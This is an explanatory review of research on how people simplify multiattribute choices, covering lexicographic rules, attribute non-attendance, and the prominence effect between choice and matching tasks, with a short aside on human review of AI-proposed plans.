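# Which attributes people keep and which they ignore when they simplify a choice: prominence and evaluability

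## What does it mean to ignore an attribute?

Multiattribute choice is choice between options that differ in more than one attribute, such as apartments that differ in price, location, security deposit and amenities (Goh and Stevens, 2021). Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have studied such choices for more than half a century, and they have often found that people simplify them by considering only a few attributes. Two findings help to predict which attributes people keep. The prominence effect is that people give the most important attribute more weight when they pick an option than when they adjust the options until they are equally good. The evaluability effect is that an attribute has less influence when people cannot tell whether a value on it is good or bad. Researchers have used "ignore" to mean at least four different things when describing what people do with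 the other attributes.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) listed "which job to take" among the everyday choices whose alternatives vary in several ways. Suppose an applicant has two job offers. One is a research post that pays $52,000 a year, which she rates 8 out of 10 for interest. The other is an accounts post that pays $60,000, which she rates 5. The two posts are her options. Interest and pay are attributes, the respects in which the options differ, and 8 out of 10 or $52,000 is a value on an attribute. Neither post is better on both attributes, so she faces a trade-off, meaning she can have more of one only by accepting less of the other.

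### Three ways to settle the job choice

The textbook answer is to weigh everything. Goh and Stevens describe the weighted additive rule, the usual standard for how such a choice ought to go: multiply each of an option's values by the importance of that attribute, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. For the two jobs the total is

V = w(interest) × interest + w(pay) × pay.

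Pay first has to go on a scale comparable with interest. If $40,000 counts as 0 and $80,000 as 10, then $52,000 is 3 and $60,000 is 5. If the applicant gives interest a weight of 0.6 and pay a weight of 0.4, the research post scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0 and the accounts post scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.0, so she chooses research. If the accounts post paid $70,000, it would also score 6.0, and above that salary she would choose accounts. Her strategy is compensatory, because a strength on one attribute can make up for a weakness on another. She took pay into account even though she turned down the better-paid job at the original salaries.

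Under the lexicographic rule, she compares the jobs on the most important attribute, takes the better one, and turns to the next attribute only to break a tie. (The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.) If interest comes first for her, she takes the research post whether accounts pays $60,000 or $600,000. If pay comes first, she takes the accounts job even if it pays only a dollar more. Much depends on what she treats as a tie. Someone who only sorts jobs into dull and bearable may rate the two posts the same on interest, and then pay decides.

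Tversky proposed another noncompensatory strategy, elimination by aspects, in 1972. An aspect is either a feature that an option has or lacks, or a cutoff on a continuous attribute, such as a maximum price. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) describe the steps in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. The person selects an aspect, with a probability proportional to its weight, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Aspects that all the remaining options share do not affect the choice, since they cannot eliminate anything. Suppose that the applicant has two aspects in mind: interest of at least 7, with a weight of 3, and pay of at least $55,000, with a weight of 2. Only the research post meets the interest cutoff and only the accounts post meets the pay cutoff, so the first aspect she selects determines her choice. She has a 3/(3 + 2), or 60 percent, chance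 of selecting interest and taking the research post; otherwise she selects pay and takes the accounts post. If $55,000 is her only cutoff for pay, raising the accounts salary from $60,000 to $75,000 does not make her more likely to choose that post.

Kohli and Jedidi proved that elimination by aspects is equivalent to a lexicographic rule in which the order of the aspects is random on each occasion. This agrees with Tversky's remark, which they quote, that the process is entirely deterministic at any given moment and the probabilities reflect the different states of mind a person may be in at different moments. A job applicant who chooses this way may ignore salary today and decide by salary alone next week, so one choice in which she ignored an attribute is weak evidence that she ignores it in general.

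*Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (Slovic, 1974) gives the example of a car buyer who rules out every car without an automatic transmission, then every car above $4,000, and so on until one car is left. The psychologist Paul Slovic reports Tversky's argument that this procedure is appealing because it is easy to apply and justify, and needs no relative weights or other arithmetic. In *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) fitted a compensatory and a lexicographic model to people's stated preferences and tested both on preferences held back from the fitting. The compensatory model predicted better overall, but the lexicographic model did better for a considerable minority of participants. This suggests that some people, but not all, simplify this drastically.

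### Ways of asking for a preference

So far the applicant has faced a choice task: here are two options, pick one. In a matching task she sees the same two jobs with one value left blank, say the accounts salary, and fills in the figure that would make them equally attractive. With the weights above she would write $70,000. (An applicant who follows the lexicographic rule strictly, with interest first, has nothing to write, since no salary would make the duller job as good.)

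*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; reprint of a 1988 article) describes preference between options as the key element of decision theory. The theory normally assumes that a person's preference does not depend on how somebody asks for it. This assumption is called procedure invariance. If it holds, choice and matching should reveal the same preference. An applicant who wrote $70,000 as the accounts salary that would make the two jobs equally attractive will choose research when accounts pays $68,000 and accounts when it pays $72,000. A preference reversal is a change in which option she prefers when only the way of asking or showing has changed. Slovic found such reversals when he asked people to choose between alternatives that they had earlier made equal themselves. Most of them consistently chose the one that was better on the more important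 attribute.

It also matters which options a person sees together. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes joint evaluation, in which a person sees several options at once and compares them, from separate evaluation, in which she judges each in isolation. The applicant is in joint evaluation if she has both letters in front of her. If the accounts offer arrives alone and expires on Friday, before she has heard from anyone else, she is close to separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues regard the two as ends of a continuum. A house hunter who views one house at a time, for example, still remembers the last one. Experimenters get pure separate evaluation only by showing different options to different people.

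Choice and matching differ in the response a person has to give, while joint and separate evaluation differ in how many options she sees. Preferences can also reverse between joint and separate evaluation, even when the question has the same wording in both, as Hsee and colleagues document.

### Four meanings of "ignored"

Suppose the applicant takes the research post at $52,000 over the accounts post at $60,000, and a friend says she ignored the money. Her choice alone does not show that the friend is right, because the compensatory applicant, who weighed the money, made the same choice.

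A person may ignore an attribute because she never looked at it, as when a letter gives the salary on its third page and she stops reading at the second. To establish this, researchers need a record of what people look at. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, review early experiments in which people took each piece of information from an envelope on an "information board", or chose while a device followed their eyes. More recently, Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, used eye tracking to test whether people process extra information at all when a choice is already complex. An ordinary webcam can now track eye movements, and *Consumer understanding of climate targets is low and hard to improve* gives a good reason to track them, which is that information may have had no effect on people because they didn't see it.

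A record of what someone looked at is better evidence that she missed an attribute than that she used it. People can look at something and fail to notice it because their attention is elsewhere, which the review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* discusses as inattentional blindness. The same review reports that participants used up to a fifth more of the attribute information when they had an incentive to answer truthfully, so people may skip less in real choices than their looking in a hypothetical task suggests. What people say when they think aloud is also evidence, but less reliable. Slovic and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued from six experiments that people are unaware of the factors that affect their judgments.

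An applicant may also notice an attribute but be unable to tell whether its value is good. Suppose the accounts post is abroad and the letter gives the salary as 410,000 in a currency she has never used. She cares about pay and knows that more is better, but she has no idea whether this is a good salary. Hsee and colleagues reason that people in this position will, on average, treat any value as neutral, so those who see 410,000 and those who see 520,000 will give similar ratings. An experimenter can test for this by showing the two figures to separate groups, then repeating the exercise with reference information, such as the average salary in that country. If the ratings differ only when people have the average, they previously lacked a way to interpret the number. If the ratings still don't differ, it is more likely that people missed the figure or don't care much about pay. The difficulty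 shrinks when people see both figures together, because they can tell which is larger, but the applicant still couldn't say whether the difference would buy a week's groceries or a house.

A third applicant reads the salary, understands it and gives it little weight. Whether to call this ignoring is partly a matter of taste, but unlike in the other cases, a large enough rise in salary would change her mind. A statistician could show this by estimating the weight she gives to pay and to interesting work from a long series of choices in which both vary. Economists who run such studies call it attribute non-attendance when the weight is zero, and they have had trouble telling a zero weight from a small one.

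Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, explain how the standard model can mistake a low weight for no weight. It allows each attribute only two possible weights, one estimated from the data and one fixed at zero, and estimates the share of people with each. Analysts then read the share at zero as the share who ignored the attribute. But if some applicants give pay a weight of 0.4 and others 0.05, the model cannot represent both weights and may well put the second group at zero. One earlier study of this type implied that 90 percent of respondents had paid no attention to cost, which is hard to believe. Hess and colleagues reanalysed three sets of data. When they let the model estimate both weights, most attributes had some weight in both groups. When they kept the zero but allowed the other weight to vary from person to person,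 the apparent rate of ignoring fell substantially, in some cases to nothing. The opposite error is also possible, because a few people who truly give an attribute no weight can go unnoticed in a group with a low average weight.

Asking people directly does not solve this problem. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked respondents why they had ignored attributes, and concluded from the answers that the usual practice of giving every such attribute zero influence is inappropriate. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* also points out that people may ignore an attribute because it is irrelevant to them or because they need to make a complicated task manageable. People who ignore an irrelevant attribute have still chosen as they wished, but those who are simplifying the task may have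 given up something they care about.

Finally, pay may have been her tie-breaker. Here the applicant knows both salaries and would take the higher one if the jobs were equally interesting, but they aren't, so pay doesn't affect her choice. In a series of choices where interest always differs, her weight for pay will look like zero. Two tests together would show that pay is her tie-breaker. The first makes the jobs equally interesting to see whether she then chooses the higher salary. The second restores a small difference in interest and raises the less interesting job's salary as high as is believable to see whether she still turns it down. Even this can mislead if the range of salaries is too narrow. Suppose an applicant does use the weighted additive rule, with weights of 0.95 for interest and 0.05 for pay. One point of interest is worth 0.95 to her, and the entire range from $40,000 to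 $80,000 is worth only 0.5. As long as the salaries stay within that range and she rates interest in whole points, she will choose exactly as a strict lexicographic chooser would. The salaries would have to differ by more than $76,000 for pay to outweigh a single point of interest.

### Plans from AI systems

It can also be unclear what people have ignored when they choose, approve or reject plans that an AI system proposes. Some researchers would base AI safety on this arrangement. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues for an "open agency model" in place of a single AI agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out. In an open agency, generative models produce varied proposals on request, separate AI critics help people compare them, people choose, and other AI systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps under a budget and a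 schedule. Drexler has in mind large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and considers it an advantage that others can examine the plans. But people can see an attribute and still not use it, as a job applicant may do with a salary. If a manager picks the cheapest of three factory plans, she may have missed the line about the chance of a serious accident, or she may have read "0.4 percent a year" without knowing whether that is high for a factory. Moving the line to the top of the page would help in the first case, but in the second she needs to know the accident rate of existing factories.

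## Does the most important attribute count for more in choice than in matching?

Most theories of choice in the early 1970s made the chance of picking an option depend on how much each option was worth to the person, which implied that she would pick each of two equally valued options about half the time. Slovic suspected that people instead follow a rule of taking the option that is better on the more important attribute, because such a choice is easy to make and to defend. He tested this by having people make pairs of options equal in value and later choose between them.

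### Choices between options of equal value

In the first experiment, 41 male students at the University of Michigan compared two baseball players. They saw only each player's batting average and number of home runs, with one of the four numbers left blank. Each student filled in the number that would make the players equally valuable to their teams. The students did the same for two teams, using the percentage of games each team had won against the first-place team and against the last-place team. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, they ranked four players and four teams, including the pairs they had equated. Slovic surrounded these tasks with other judgments so that the students would be less likely to remember their own numbers.

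Of the 41 students, 22 ranked the player with the better batting average higher both times, and 6 ranked the player with more home runs higher both times. If they had chosen at random, there would have been about 10 in each group. The difference was larger for the teams, where 26 students twice preferred the team that had the better record against the first-place team, and 5 twice preferred the other team.

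In the second experiment, 101 students at the University of Oregon were given ten pairs of options. They also divided 100 points between the two attributes of each pair according to importance, so "more important" here means more important in the student's opinion.

| Pair | Attributes | Average points for the attribute the student rated higher | First choices that favored the option better on it |
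|---|---|---|---|
| Gift packages | Cash, value of coupon book | 73 | 88% |
| Baseball teams | Wins against first-place team, wins against last-place team | 71 | 85% |
| College applicants | English, motivation | 61 | 81% |
| Secretarial applicants | Typing speed, typing accuracy | 60 | 79% |
| Routes to work | Distance, time | 68 | 79% |
| Car tires | Cost, tread life | 58 | 79% |
| Baseball players | Home runs, batting average | 63 | 77% |
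| Readers | Speed, comprehension | 65 | 77% |
| Television commercials | Number per hour, minutes per hour | 68 | 68% |
| Athletes | Chin-ups, sit-ups | 58 | 64% |

Overall, 78 percent of first choices went to the option that was better on the more important attribute, and a week later 80 percent of the students gave the same answer. The tendency was generally stronger when the two attributes differed more in importance, but the relation was loose (a rank correlation of 0.52 across the ten pairs). For example, students saw tread life and cost as nearly equal in importance but still chose the option that was better on the more important one 79 percent of the time.

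Critics of this way of equating options had argued that filling in a blank is hard and gives people little reason to think carefully. Slovic therefore used a more laborious method in the third experiment. Fourteen students, all smokers, learned to draw a curve through all the combinations of cigarettes and money that they liked as much as a given combination. Their pay depended partly on the curves. They then chose between points on their own curves, knowing that they would receive one of the combinations they picked. Slovic excluded five students because their curves depended heavily on the starting combination. Of the other nine, five took the option with more money significantly more often than chance, one did so less regularly, one mostly took the cigarettes, and two had no consistent preference. These results give the rule some support, but the sample was very small.

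Even with better curves, people might systematically give the more important attribute too little weight when equating the options, so the options would not be equal by the standards they used when choosing. To avoid this, Slovic used no numbers in the fourth experiment. He asked 11 employees of the Oregon Research Institute to imagine hiring one of two typists. Typist A was faster, Typist B's work looked better, and he told them to assume that the two advantages exactly offset each other. Ten of the 11 picked B. In interviews with six more employees, five picked B and one refused to choose, suggesting a coin toss. One of the five kept finding further merits in B, such as intelligence and imagination, and the interviewer had to keep reminding her that the typists were equal.

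More recent experiments with this order of tasks have had similar results. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson reports that 92 percent of the general public's choices and 84 percent of experts' choices went to the treatment that was better for health.

### Why these results could be tie-breaking

A person can behave like this without violating procedure invariance. The job applicant in the earlier example wrote that a salary of $70,000 would make the accounts post as attractive as the more interesting research post. If an employer offers her those two jobs and she has to take one, she may as well take the interesting one. She is using interest only to break the tie. She gives it no more weight than she did in matching, since she would take the accounts post if it paid $70,500, as her earlier answer implied.

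Slovic recognized this possibility, noting that the wish for an easily justified choice might be a lasting influence or might matter only when nothing else decides the choice. His experiment with the typists cannot be used to tell which is true, because he made the tie part of the instructions. It is good evidence that people break ties in favor of the more important attribute, but it cannot show that they weigh attributes differently in choice and in matching.

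Slovic recalls in *The Construction of Preference* that about a decade later Tversky saw the beginnings of a general theory in these findings. The suspected flaw in the equating procedure became the theory's main hypothesis, that the prominent (or primary) attribute has less weight in matching than in choice. Neither task has to be the one that reveals what people really want. An analogy with weighing explains why the difference matters. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on the two sides of a pan balance, which is like choice, or put each in turn on a scale with a sliding weight, which is like matching. The two methods agree for physical weight. If they regularly disagreed, it would be unclear what they were measuring.

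### A comparison between separate groups

To test the hypothesis without ties, Tversky and colleagues gave the choice task and the matching task to separate groups. In one problem, people had to hire a production engineer. Candidate X scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and Candidate Y scored 78 and 91. The instructions described technical knowledge as more important. One group chose a candidate. People in the matching group each filled in whichever of the four scores was missing from their table.

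The researchers had to infer each person's preference between X and Y from the number that person wrote in the blank. Suppose the blank is Y's score for human relations, which is actually 91. Someone who writes 85 thinks Y needs only an 85 to be as good as X, so she should prefer the real Y. If she writes 95, the real Y falls short and she should prefer X. If she writes 91, she is indifferent. The same reasoning applies when the blank is one of X's scores. For example, someone who writes 84 for X's technical knowledge, which is actually 86, should prefer X.

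In choice, 65 percent favored X, the technically stronger candidate, compared with 34 percent in matching. Tie-breaking could explain this difference only if about 31 percent of people regarded the two candidates as exactly equal. There is no reason to expect that, because the researchers had set the scores and the respondents had not adjusted them. Each person did only one of the tasks, but if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least 31 percent of people would have favored a different candidate had they done the other task.

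The gap was larger in a problem about traffic accidents, which kill about 600 people a year in the scenario. Program X would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and Program Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. Deaths are the primary attribute and cost is the secondary attribute. When the blank was the cost of Program X, people who wrote less than $55 million were counted as preferring Y, because $55 million was more than they thought X was worth.

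| Problem | Primary attribute | Secondary attribute | Favored the option better on the primary attribute, in choice | The same, in matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production engineer | Technical knowledge | Human relations | 65% | 34% |
| Traffic accidents | Deaths | Cost | 67% | 4% |

In the second row, Program X saves 70 more lives than Program Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each additional life. Two thirds of the people who chose between the programs were willing to spend that, but almost everyone who filled in a blank gave an answer implying that it was too much. A government that used a matching survey to set its road safety budget would therefore spend far less than one that asked citizens to choose between programs.

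Slovic reports that the primary attribute had more weight in choice than in matching in all six problems Tversky and colleagues used. This gap might arise because people who choose see four numbers, while people who match see only three. Tversky and colleagues addressed this possibility with intermediate conditions that gave both groups the same information, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

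The prominence effect can occur even when most people choose the option that is worse on the primary attribute. *Studying the prominence effect amid the COVID-19 crisis* describes a later experiment with a problem much like the one about traffic, with costs in pounds. In the control group, 47.1 percent chose the program that saved more lives, and the majority took the cheaper one. But in matching, 98 percent thought £55 million was too much to pay for the program that saved more lives, so far more people chose it than matching implied. Among participants in the role of the treasury, only 30.6 percent chose the expensive program, but this was still much more than matching implied, since 95 percent thought its price too high. One has to compare the two tasks to see the effect, because the choices alone would suggest that people cared mainly about cost.

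### The contingent weighting model

Tversky and colleagues explained these differences with a contingent weighting model, so called because the weight of an attribute is contingent on the task. In its linear form, the value of an option is

value = primary + θ × secondary,

where θ (theta) is the number of points on the primary attribute that one point on the secondary attribute is worth. If θ is 0.6, for example, ten points for human relations make up for six points of technical knowledge. Procedure invariance requires θ to be the same in choice and matching. The prominence hypothesis is that it is smaller in choice.

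Suppose a person's θ in matching is 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration. If her θ in choice is 0.82 times as large, it is 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.492. These values give the following results for the two engineers.

| Task | θ | Candidate X (86, 76) | Candidate Y (78, 91) | Better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.600 | 86 + 45.6 = 131.6 | 78 + 54.6 = 132.6 | Y |
| Choice | 0.492 | 86 + 37.4 = 123.4 | 78 + 44.8 = 122.8 | X |

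If Y's human relations score were blank, she would fill in about 89, because Y would need about 13 points (8/0.6) more than X's 76 to make up for being 8 points lower in technical knowledge. Y's actual score is 91, so her matching answer favors Y, even though she would choose X.

A fairly small change in weight is enough to produce this reversal. X leads by 8 points on technical knowledge and Y leads by 15 on human relations, so the candidates are equal when θ is 8/15, or about 0.533. Anyone whose θ is above that in matching and below it in choice will switch. If everyone's θ in choice is 0.82 times its value in matching, the people who switch are those whose θ in matching is between 0.533 and 0.650. People below that range favor X in both tasks, and people above it favor Y in both. To reproduce the experimental result, about 31 percent of people would have to be in this narrow range, unless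 θ shrank by more for some of them.

### What the model assumes

The prominence hypothesis would be wrong if, across a range of problems, people favored the primary attribute no more in choice than in matching. The linear model makes further assumptions, any of which could be wrong even if the hypothesis is right.

One assumption of the linear form is that a point is worth the same anywhere on the scale. A person who chooses an engineer with scores of 86 and 76 over one with 78 and 91 should also choose 76 and 66 over 68 and 81, because the differences between the engineers are the same. If she doesn't, no single θ can describe her choices. That would be evidence against the linear form, but perhaps not against Tversky and colleagues' more general versions, in which trade-offs between attributes still depend on the kind of response.

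The model also uses the same θ for matching whichever value is blank, which is doubtful. Slovic describes evidence that an attribute gains weight when the answer is in the same units as the attribute, so people who state a price give money more weight. When he and two colleagues offered gambles with prizes such as a dinner for two instead of cash, reversals between choosing and pricing fell from 41 to 24 percent. In the traffic problem, people who filled in a cost may therefore have given cost more weight than people who filled in a number of deaths. Having different groups fill in different values is a safeguard, because an experimenter who always left the cost blank could mistake an effect of the units for an effect of prominence.

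Another assumption is that only the weights change between tasks, while an apartment's rent, say, seems just as good or bad in both. *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, by Mellers, Weber and colleagues, gives this some support. They studied choices between apartments and ratings of their attractiveness. The attribute that people judged more important affected their choices more than their ratings. The researchers could explain this using the same underlying values for both tasks, provided that people changed either their weights or their strategies.

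The most serious rival to contingent weighting is the view that people keep the same attribute weights across tasks but combine the attributes differently. In experiments with gambles, Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, found that contingent weighting could not account for the differences between attractiveness ratings and buying prices. They proposed that people add a gamble's attributes when they rate it and multiply them when they price it.

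Two gambles show how this would work: a 94 percent chance of $3 and a 5 percent chance of $56.70. Multiplying the chance by the prize gives $2.82 for the first and $2.84 for the second, so the second should fetch a very slightly higher price. If people instead simply add percentage points and dollars, the first gamble scores 97 and the second 61.7, and the first looks much better. The order has reversed although the numbers that went into the calculation are the same. (Real people would use subjective versions of both numbers, but the principle does not depend on that.)

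In *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992) found the same pattern of adding and multiplying in further experiments, and the reversals persisted when students had a financial incentive to rank the gambles consistently. But the students also did a task closer to choice, in which they picked the better of two gambles and stated how strongly they preferred it. The researchers described these answers with a model in which an attribute's weight depends on how much the two gambles differ on it. So even the rival account has changing weights when people compare two options directly. These experiments give good reason to doubt that contingent weighting explains every difference between ways of asking. They are weaker evidence about the problems on engineers or road safety, where the comparison is between choice and matching and no probabilities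 are involved.

### Less weight or no weight

People who choose the technically stronger engineer may still have given some weight to human relations. In the worked example, its weight, θ, falls from 0.6 in matching to 0.492 in choice, which is well above zero. If Y had scored 93 for human relations instead of 91, his total in choice would be 78 + 0.492 × 93 = 123.8, and the chooser would hire him over X. Someone who ignored human relations would hire X even if Y scored 100 for it.

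The same percentages could arise if many people gave the less important attribute moderately less weight in choice than in matching, or if some people ignored it entirely. Tversky and colleagues suggested that choice encourages simpler reasoning, such as the lexicographic rule. Suppose that everyone weighs human relations as in matching, except for a group who decide by technical knowledge alone. In matching, 34 percent favor X, so to reach 65 percent in choice this group would have to make up about 47 percent of people (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.47 = 0.65). In the traffic problem, it would have to make up about two thirds.

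As with the job applicant's salary, we could tell these possibilities apart by making Y better and better at human relations, because people who use the lexicographic rule would never switch to him.

Tests of this kind with gambles count against the lexicographic rule, at least as a general description of how people choose. Birnbaum (2010) examined lexicographic semiorders, which are lexicographic rules that treat small differences as ties. Under such a rule, once a large enough difference on the first attribute settles the choice, no improvement in the other attributes can reverse it. Two small advantages on different attributes also cannot combine to decide the choice, because the person considers one attribute at a time and each advantage is too small to matter on its own. Birnbaum found that people's choices between gambles systematically violated both principles.

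## What makes one attribute prominent?

The contingent weighting model describes how much less the secondary attribute counts in choice than in matching, but it does not explain why. Several explanations predict the same result when an experiment uses only those two tasks. To distinguish between them, many later experiments add a third task, such as rating each option from 0 to 100.

### The kind of answer people give

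Tversky and colleagues proposed compatibility as an explanation, the idea that information has more influence on an answer that it resembles. In the simplest version, scale compatibility, the information and the answer share units, such as dollars. Scale compatibility cannot fully explain the prominence effect because it sometimes predicts the opposite, as Selart (1996) points out in *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice*. If money is the prominent attribute and people fill in a missing sum of money, the shared units should give money more weight in matching than in choice.

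Strategy compatibility concerns the kind of thinking a task calls for. A person can pick the better of two engineers on technical knowledge alone, but to fill in a missing score, they have to work out how much of one attribute is worth how much of the other. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, tested this with options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the more important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they did matching or stated what the options were worth in money. Ratings fell in between. These differences were much larger than any effect of shared units. Fischer and Hawkins concluded that what matters is whether the task is qualitative or quantitative, although counting a judgment of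 how strongly one prefers something as qualitative seems a little odd.

Fischer, Carmon and colleagues (1999) later addressed that oddity in *Goal-based construction of preferences*. They argued that the prominent attribute gets more weight when the goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Someone who judges how strongly she prefers an option is telling options apart, whatever form her answer takes. Choices can also be used to make options equal, as when decision analysts look for a person's point of indifference by offering her a series of choices and changing one value until she switches. Fischer and colleagues included this method in their research and reported that three studies strongly supported the task-goal account over its competitors.

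### Making one option look better

A group of Swedish psychologists suspected that people change how they see the options when they choose. On this restructuring account, a person tries to see one option as clearly better by playing up the difference on the important attribute and playing down the other. A job applicant leaning toward the research post may start to feel that the $8,000 she would give up isn't that much. Under contingent weighting, the $8,000 would seem as large as before, and only the weight she gives to pay would change.

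In *Preference Judgments and Choice*, Montgomery, Gärling and colleagues (1990) gave 80 students pairs of options based on the matching answers of other students. Some chose between the options, some rated them side by side, and some rated each on a separate page. The option that was better on the more important attribute came out ahead about 70 percent of the time in choice, 60 percent in side-by-side ratings and 53 percent in separate ratings. The students also rated, on a 13-point scale, how far each value, such as a salary of 20,000 kronor, helped or hindered what they wanted. Their ratings of the more important attribute's two values differed by 4.6 points among students who chose and 1.1 among those who rated the options separately. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the task made no further difference.

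Restructuring predicts this, but students could also have chosen an option first and then rated its values to fit their choice. The gap was nearly as wide (4.4 points) when students rated two options side by side without choosing, so seeing the options together may have mattered more than having to choose.

Montgomery, Selart and colleagues (1994), in *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy*, asked some of their 72 students to think aloud, so that restructuring could be observed as it happened. One problem was to pick a book for a train ride, where the more interesting book would last three hours and the duller one five. Many students argued that a short book was no drawback because they could read it slowly, or twice. Students who chose made an average of 5.9 such arguments across the eight problems, compared with 3.1 for students who rated the options. But the students who rated favored the prominent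 attribute as much as those who chose. In each of the six groups, the option that was better on the prominent attribute won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, against three competitors. So people do restructure, but the prominence effect also appears when they restructure less.

### Whether people can avoid the trade-off

If ratings and choices both favor the prominent attribute, matching may be the unusual task. In matching, a person sees a difference on one attribute and must produce a difference of equal worth on the other, so she cannot avoid the trade-off as she can when choosing or rating. Selart and his colleagues call this explanation "structure compatibility".

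Selart tested it with medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief, each scored from 0 to 100. In a matching task, 40 students on average treated one point of effectiveness as worth 1.89 points of pain relief. Selart then made pairs in which the less effective treatment was slightly better at that rate. Some had small differences, such as a treatment with 41 for effectiveness and 36 for pain relief against one with 36 and 46. Others had large differences, such as 41 and 1 against 1 and 78. He expected small differences to encourage people to trade off the attributes, as in matching, and large ones to encourage them to decide by effectiveness alone.

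In two experiments, people favored the more effective treatment in both choices and ratings, and did so more when the differences were large. The results for large differences are weak evidence because a treatment that scores 1 out of 100 for effectiveness hardly works, so it is not surprising that a patient would turn it down. Selart's exchange rate of 1.89 came from differences of up to 25 points among scores between 30 and 70, and there is little reason to think it holds for scores near zero.

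The pairs with small differences are more informative. In a further experiment, Selart raised pain relief in the less effective treatment from 46 to 50. Anyone who chose that treatment now gave up 5 points of effectiveness for 14 points of pain relief, or 2.8 points of relief for each point of effectiveness. The prominence effect disappeared from choices between such pairs. These participants had not been ignoring pain relief, since a larger advantage in it affected their choices.

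### A reason that is easy to defend

Slovic originally proposed that people want a choice they can justify. If they mainly want to justify it to others, the prominence effect should grow when they have an audience. Selart told some students that their answers were confidential and others that a class would discuss them, and asked the second group for written reasons. In later experiments, participants had to give reasons after every answer, and finally to answer as if they were physicians. None of this reliably changed the effect, though Selart allows that the pressure may have been too weak. People may also want a good reason for their own peace of mind, even when their answers are confidential.

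In his thesis, *Preference Reversals in Judgment and Choice*, Selart concluded that no single explanation was sufficient. He found structure compatibility more viable overall, though restructuring explained choices better than it explained ratings. The structure compatibility and task-goal accounts have the best support and are similar. Both imply that people rely on the prominent attribute when a task lets them answer without working out a trade-off.

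### Finding out which attribute is prominent

None of these accounts predicts which attribute will be prominent, and researchers have guessed wrong. Montgomery and colleagues assumed in 1990 that a hungry person choosing a restaurant would care most about portion size. Participants chose the restaurant with bigger portions only 15 percent of the time, and the researchers left this problem out of their main averages. In the 1994 study they treated taste as prominent, because most participants said it was more important. Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, asked whether the probability of winning is the prominent attribute of a gamble.

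An attribute can also gain influence in choice because it is easy to compare. Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, contrasted price with brand name. A shopper can see at once that one toaster costs $12 less than another, but she cannot subtract one brand from another. A brand name is more informative when she considers a toaster on its own. In their studies, easily compared attributes such as price counted for more when people compared products directly, and attributes such as brand counted for more when people judged each product separately. The studies compared choosing with judging one option at a time, so the results are not evidence about matching. They do show that an attribute can gain influence in choice without being more important to people, since a shopper may care more about brand and still decide by price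 because the prices are next to each other on the shelf.

### Safer treatments at a higher price

The most direct evidence on safety comes from Persson, whose participants took the role of health-care professionals. In one scenario, about 1,000 Swedish adults had a cancer that would kill them within a year without treatment. One treatment cost 1 million kronor per patient and would immediately kill 1 percent of patients. The other was the same except that it would kill nobody and its cost was left blank. Participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote 1.2 million kronor considered it fair to pay an extra 200,000 kronor per patient to remove the risk, or 20 million kronor per death avoided. In the second scenario, about 300 patients were bedridden with a herniated spinal disc, and the riskier treatment would paralyze 2 percent of them from the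 waist down.

After some unrelated questions, participants saw the same treatments with their own figure filled in, and had to choose one. Persson ran the study with members of the Swedish public and then with people on the mailing list of an international society for health-care priority setting. Most of the second group had worked on priority setting as researchers, policy makers or clinicians.

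| Group | Scenario | Participants kept in the analysis | Chose the safer, more expensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Cancer | 660 of 1,217 | 90% |
| Public | Spinal disc | 844 of 1,217 | 94% |
| Experts | Cancer | 107 of 126 | 81% |
| Experts | Spinal disc | 113 of 126 | 86% |

The experts favored safety only somewhat less than the public did (84 percent overall, compared with 92 percent). Experts with direct experience of setting priorities answered much like the other experts.

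Persson excluded everyone who gave the safer treatment a cost no higher than that of the riskier one. Persson had planned this in advance, and it was sensible, because a safer treatment that costs no more is the better treatment and choosing it is not evidence of prominence. Persson thinks most of these answers were protests against putting a price on health. But the rule removed 46 percent of the public sample in the cancer scenario and 31 percent in the other, so the results apply only to people who were willing and able to name a price. The excluded participants may well have cared even more about safety.

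As in Slovic's first experiments, participants may have used safety only to break a tie. Persson acknowledges that the results show how many people lean toward safety but not how strongly. Measuring that would require raising the price of the safer treatment until people switched.

### The appeal of zero

In both of Persson's scenarios, the safer treatment had no risk of the serious complication. Persson suspects that the effect would be weaker if people had to choose between risks of 1 and 2 percent, and cites *Much Ado About Nothing*, in which Zhang and Slovic (2017) found that people strongly preferred options with a chance that no one would die, even when the expected loss was relatively high. They suggest that such an option is easy to defend. They found this preference only when they described outcomes as losses, not as gains.

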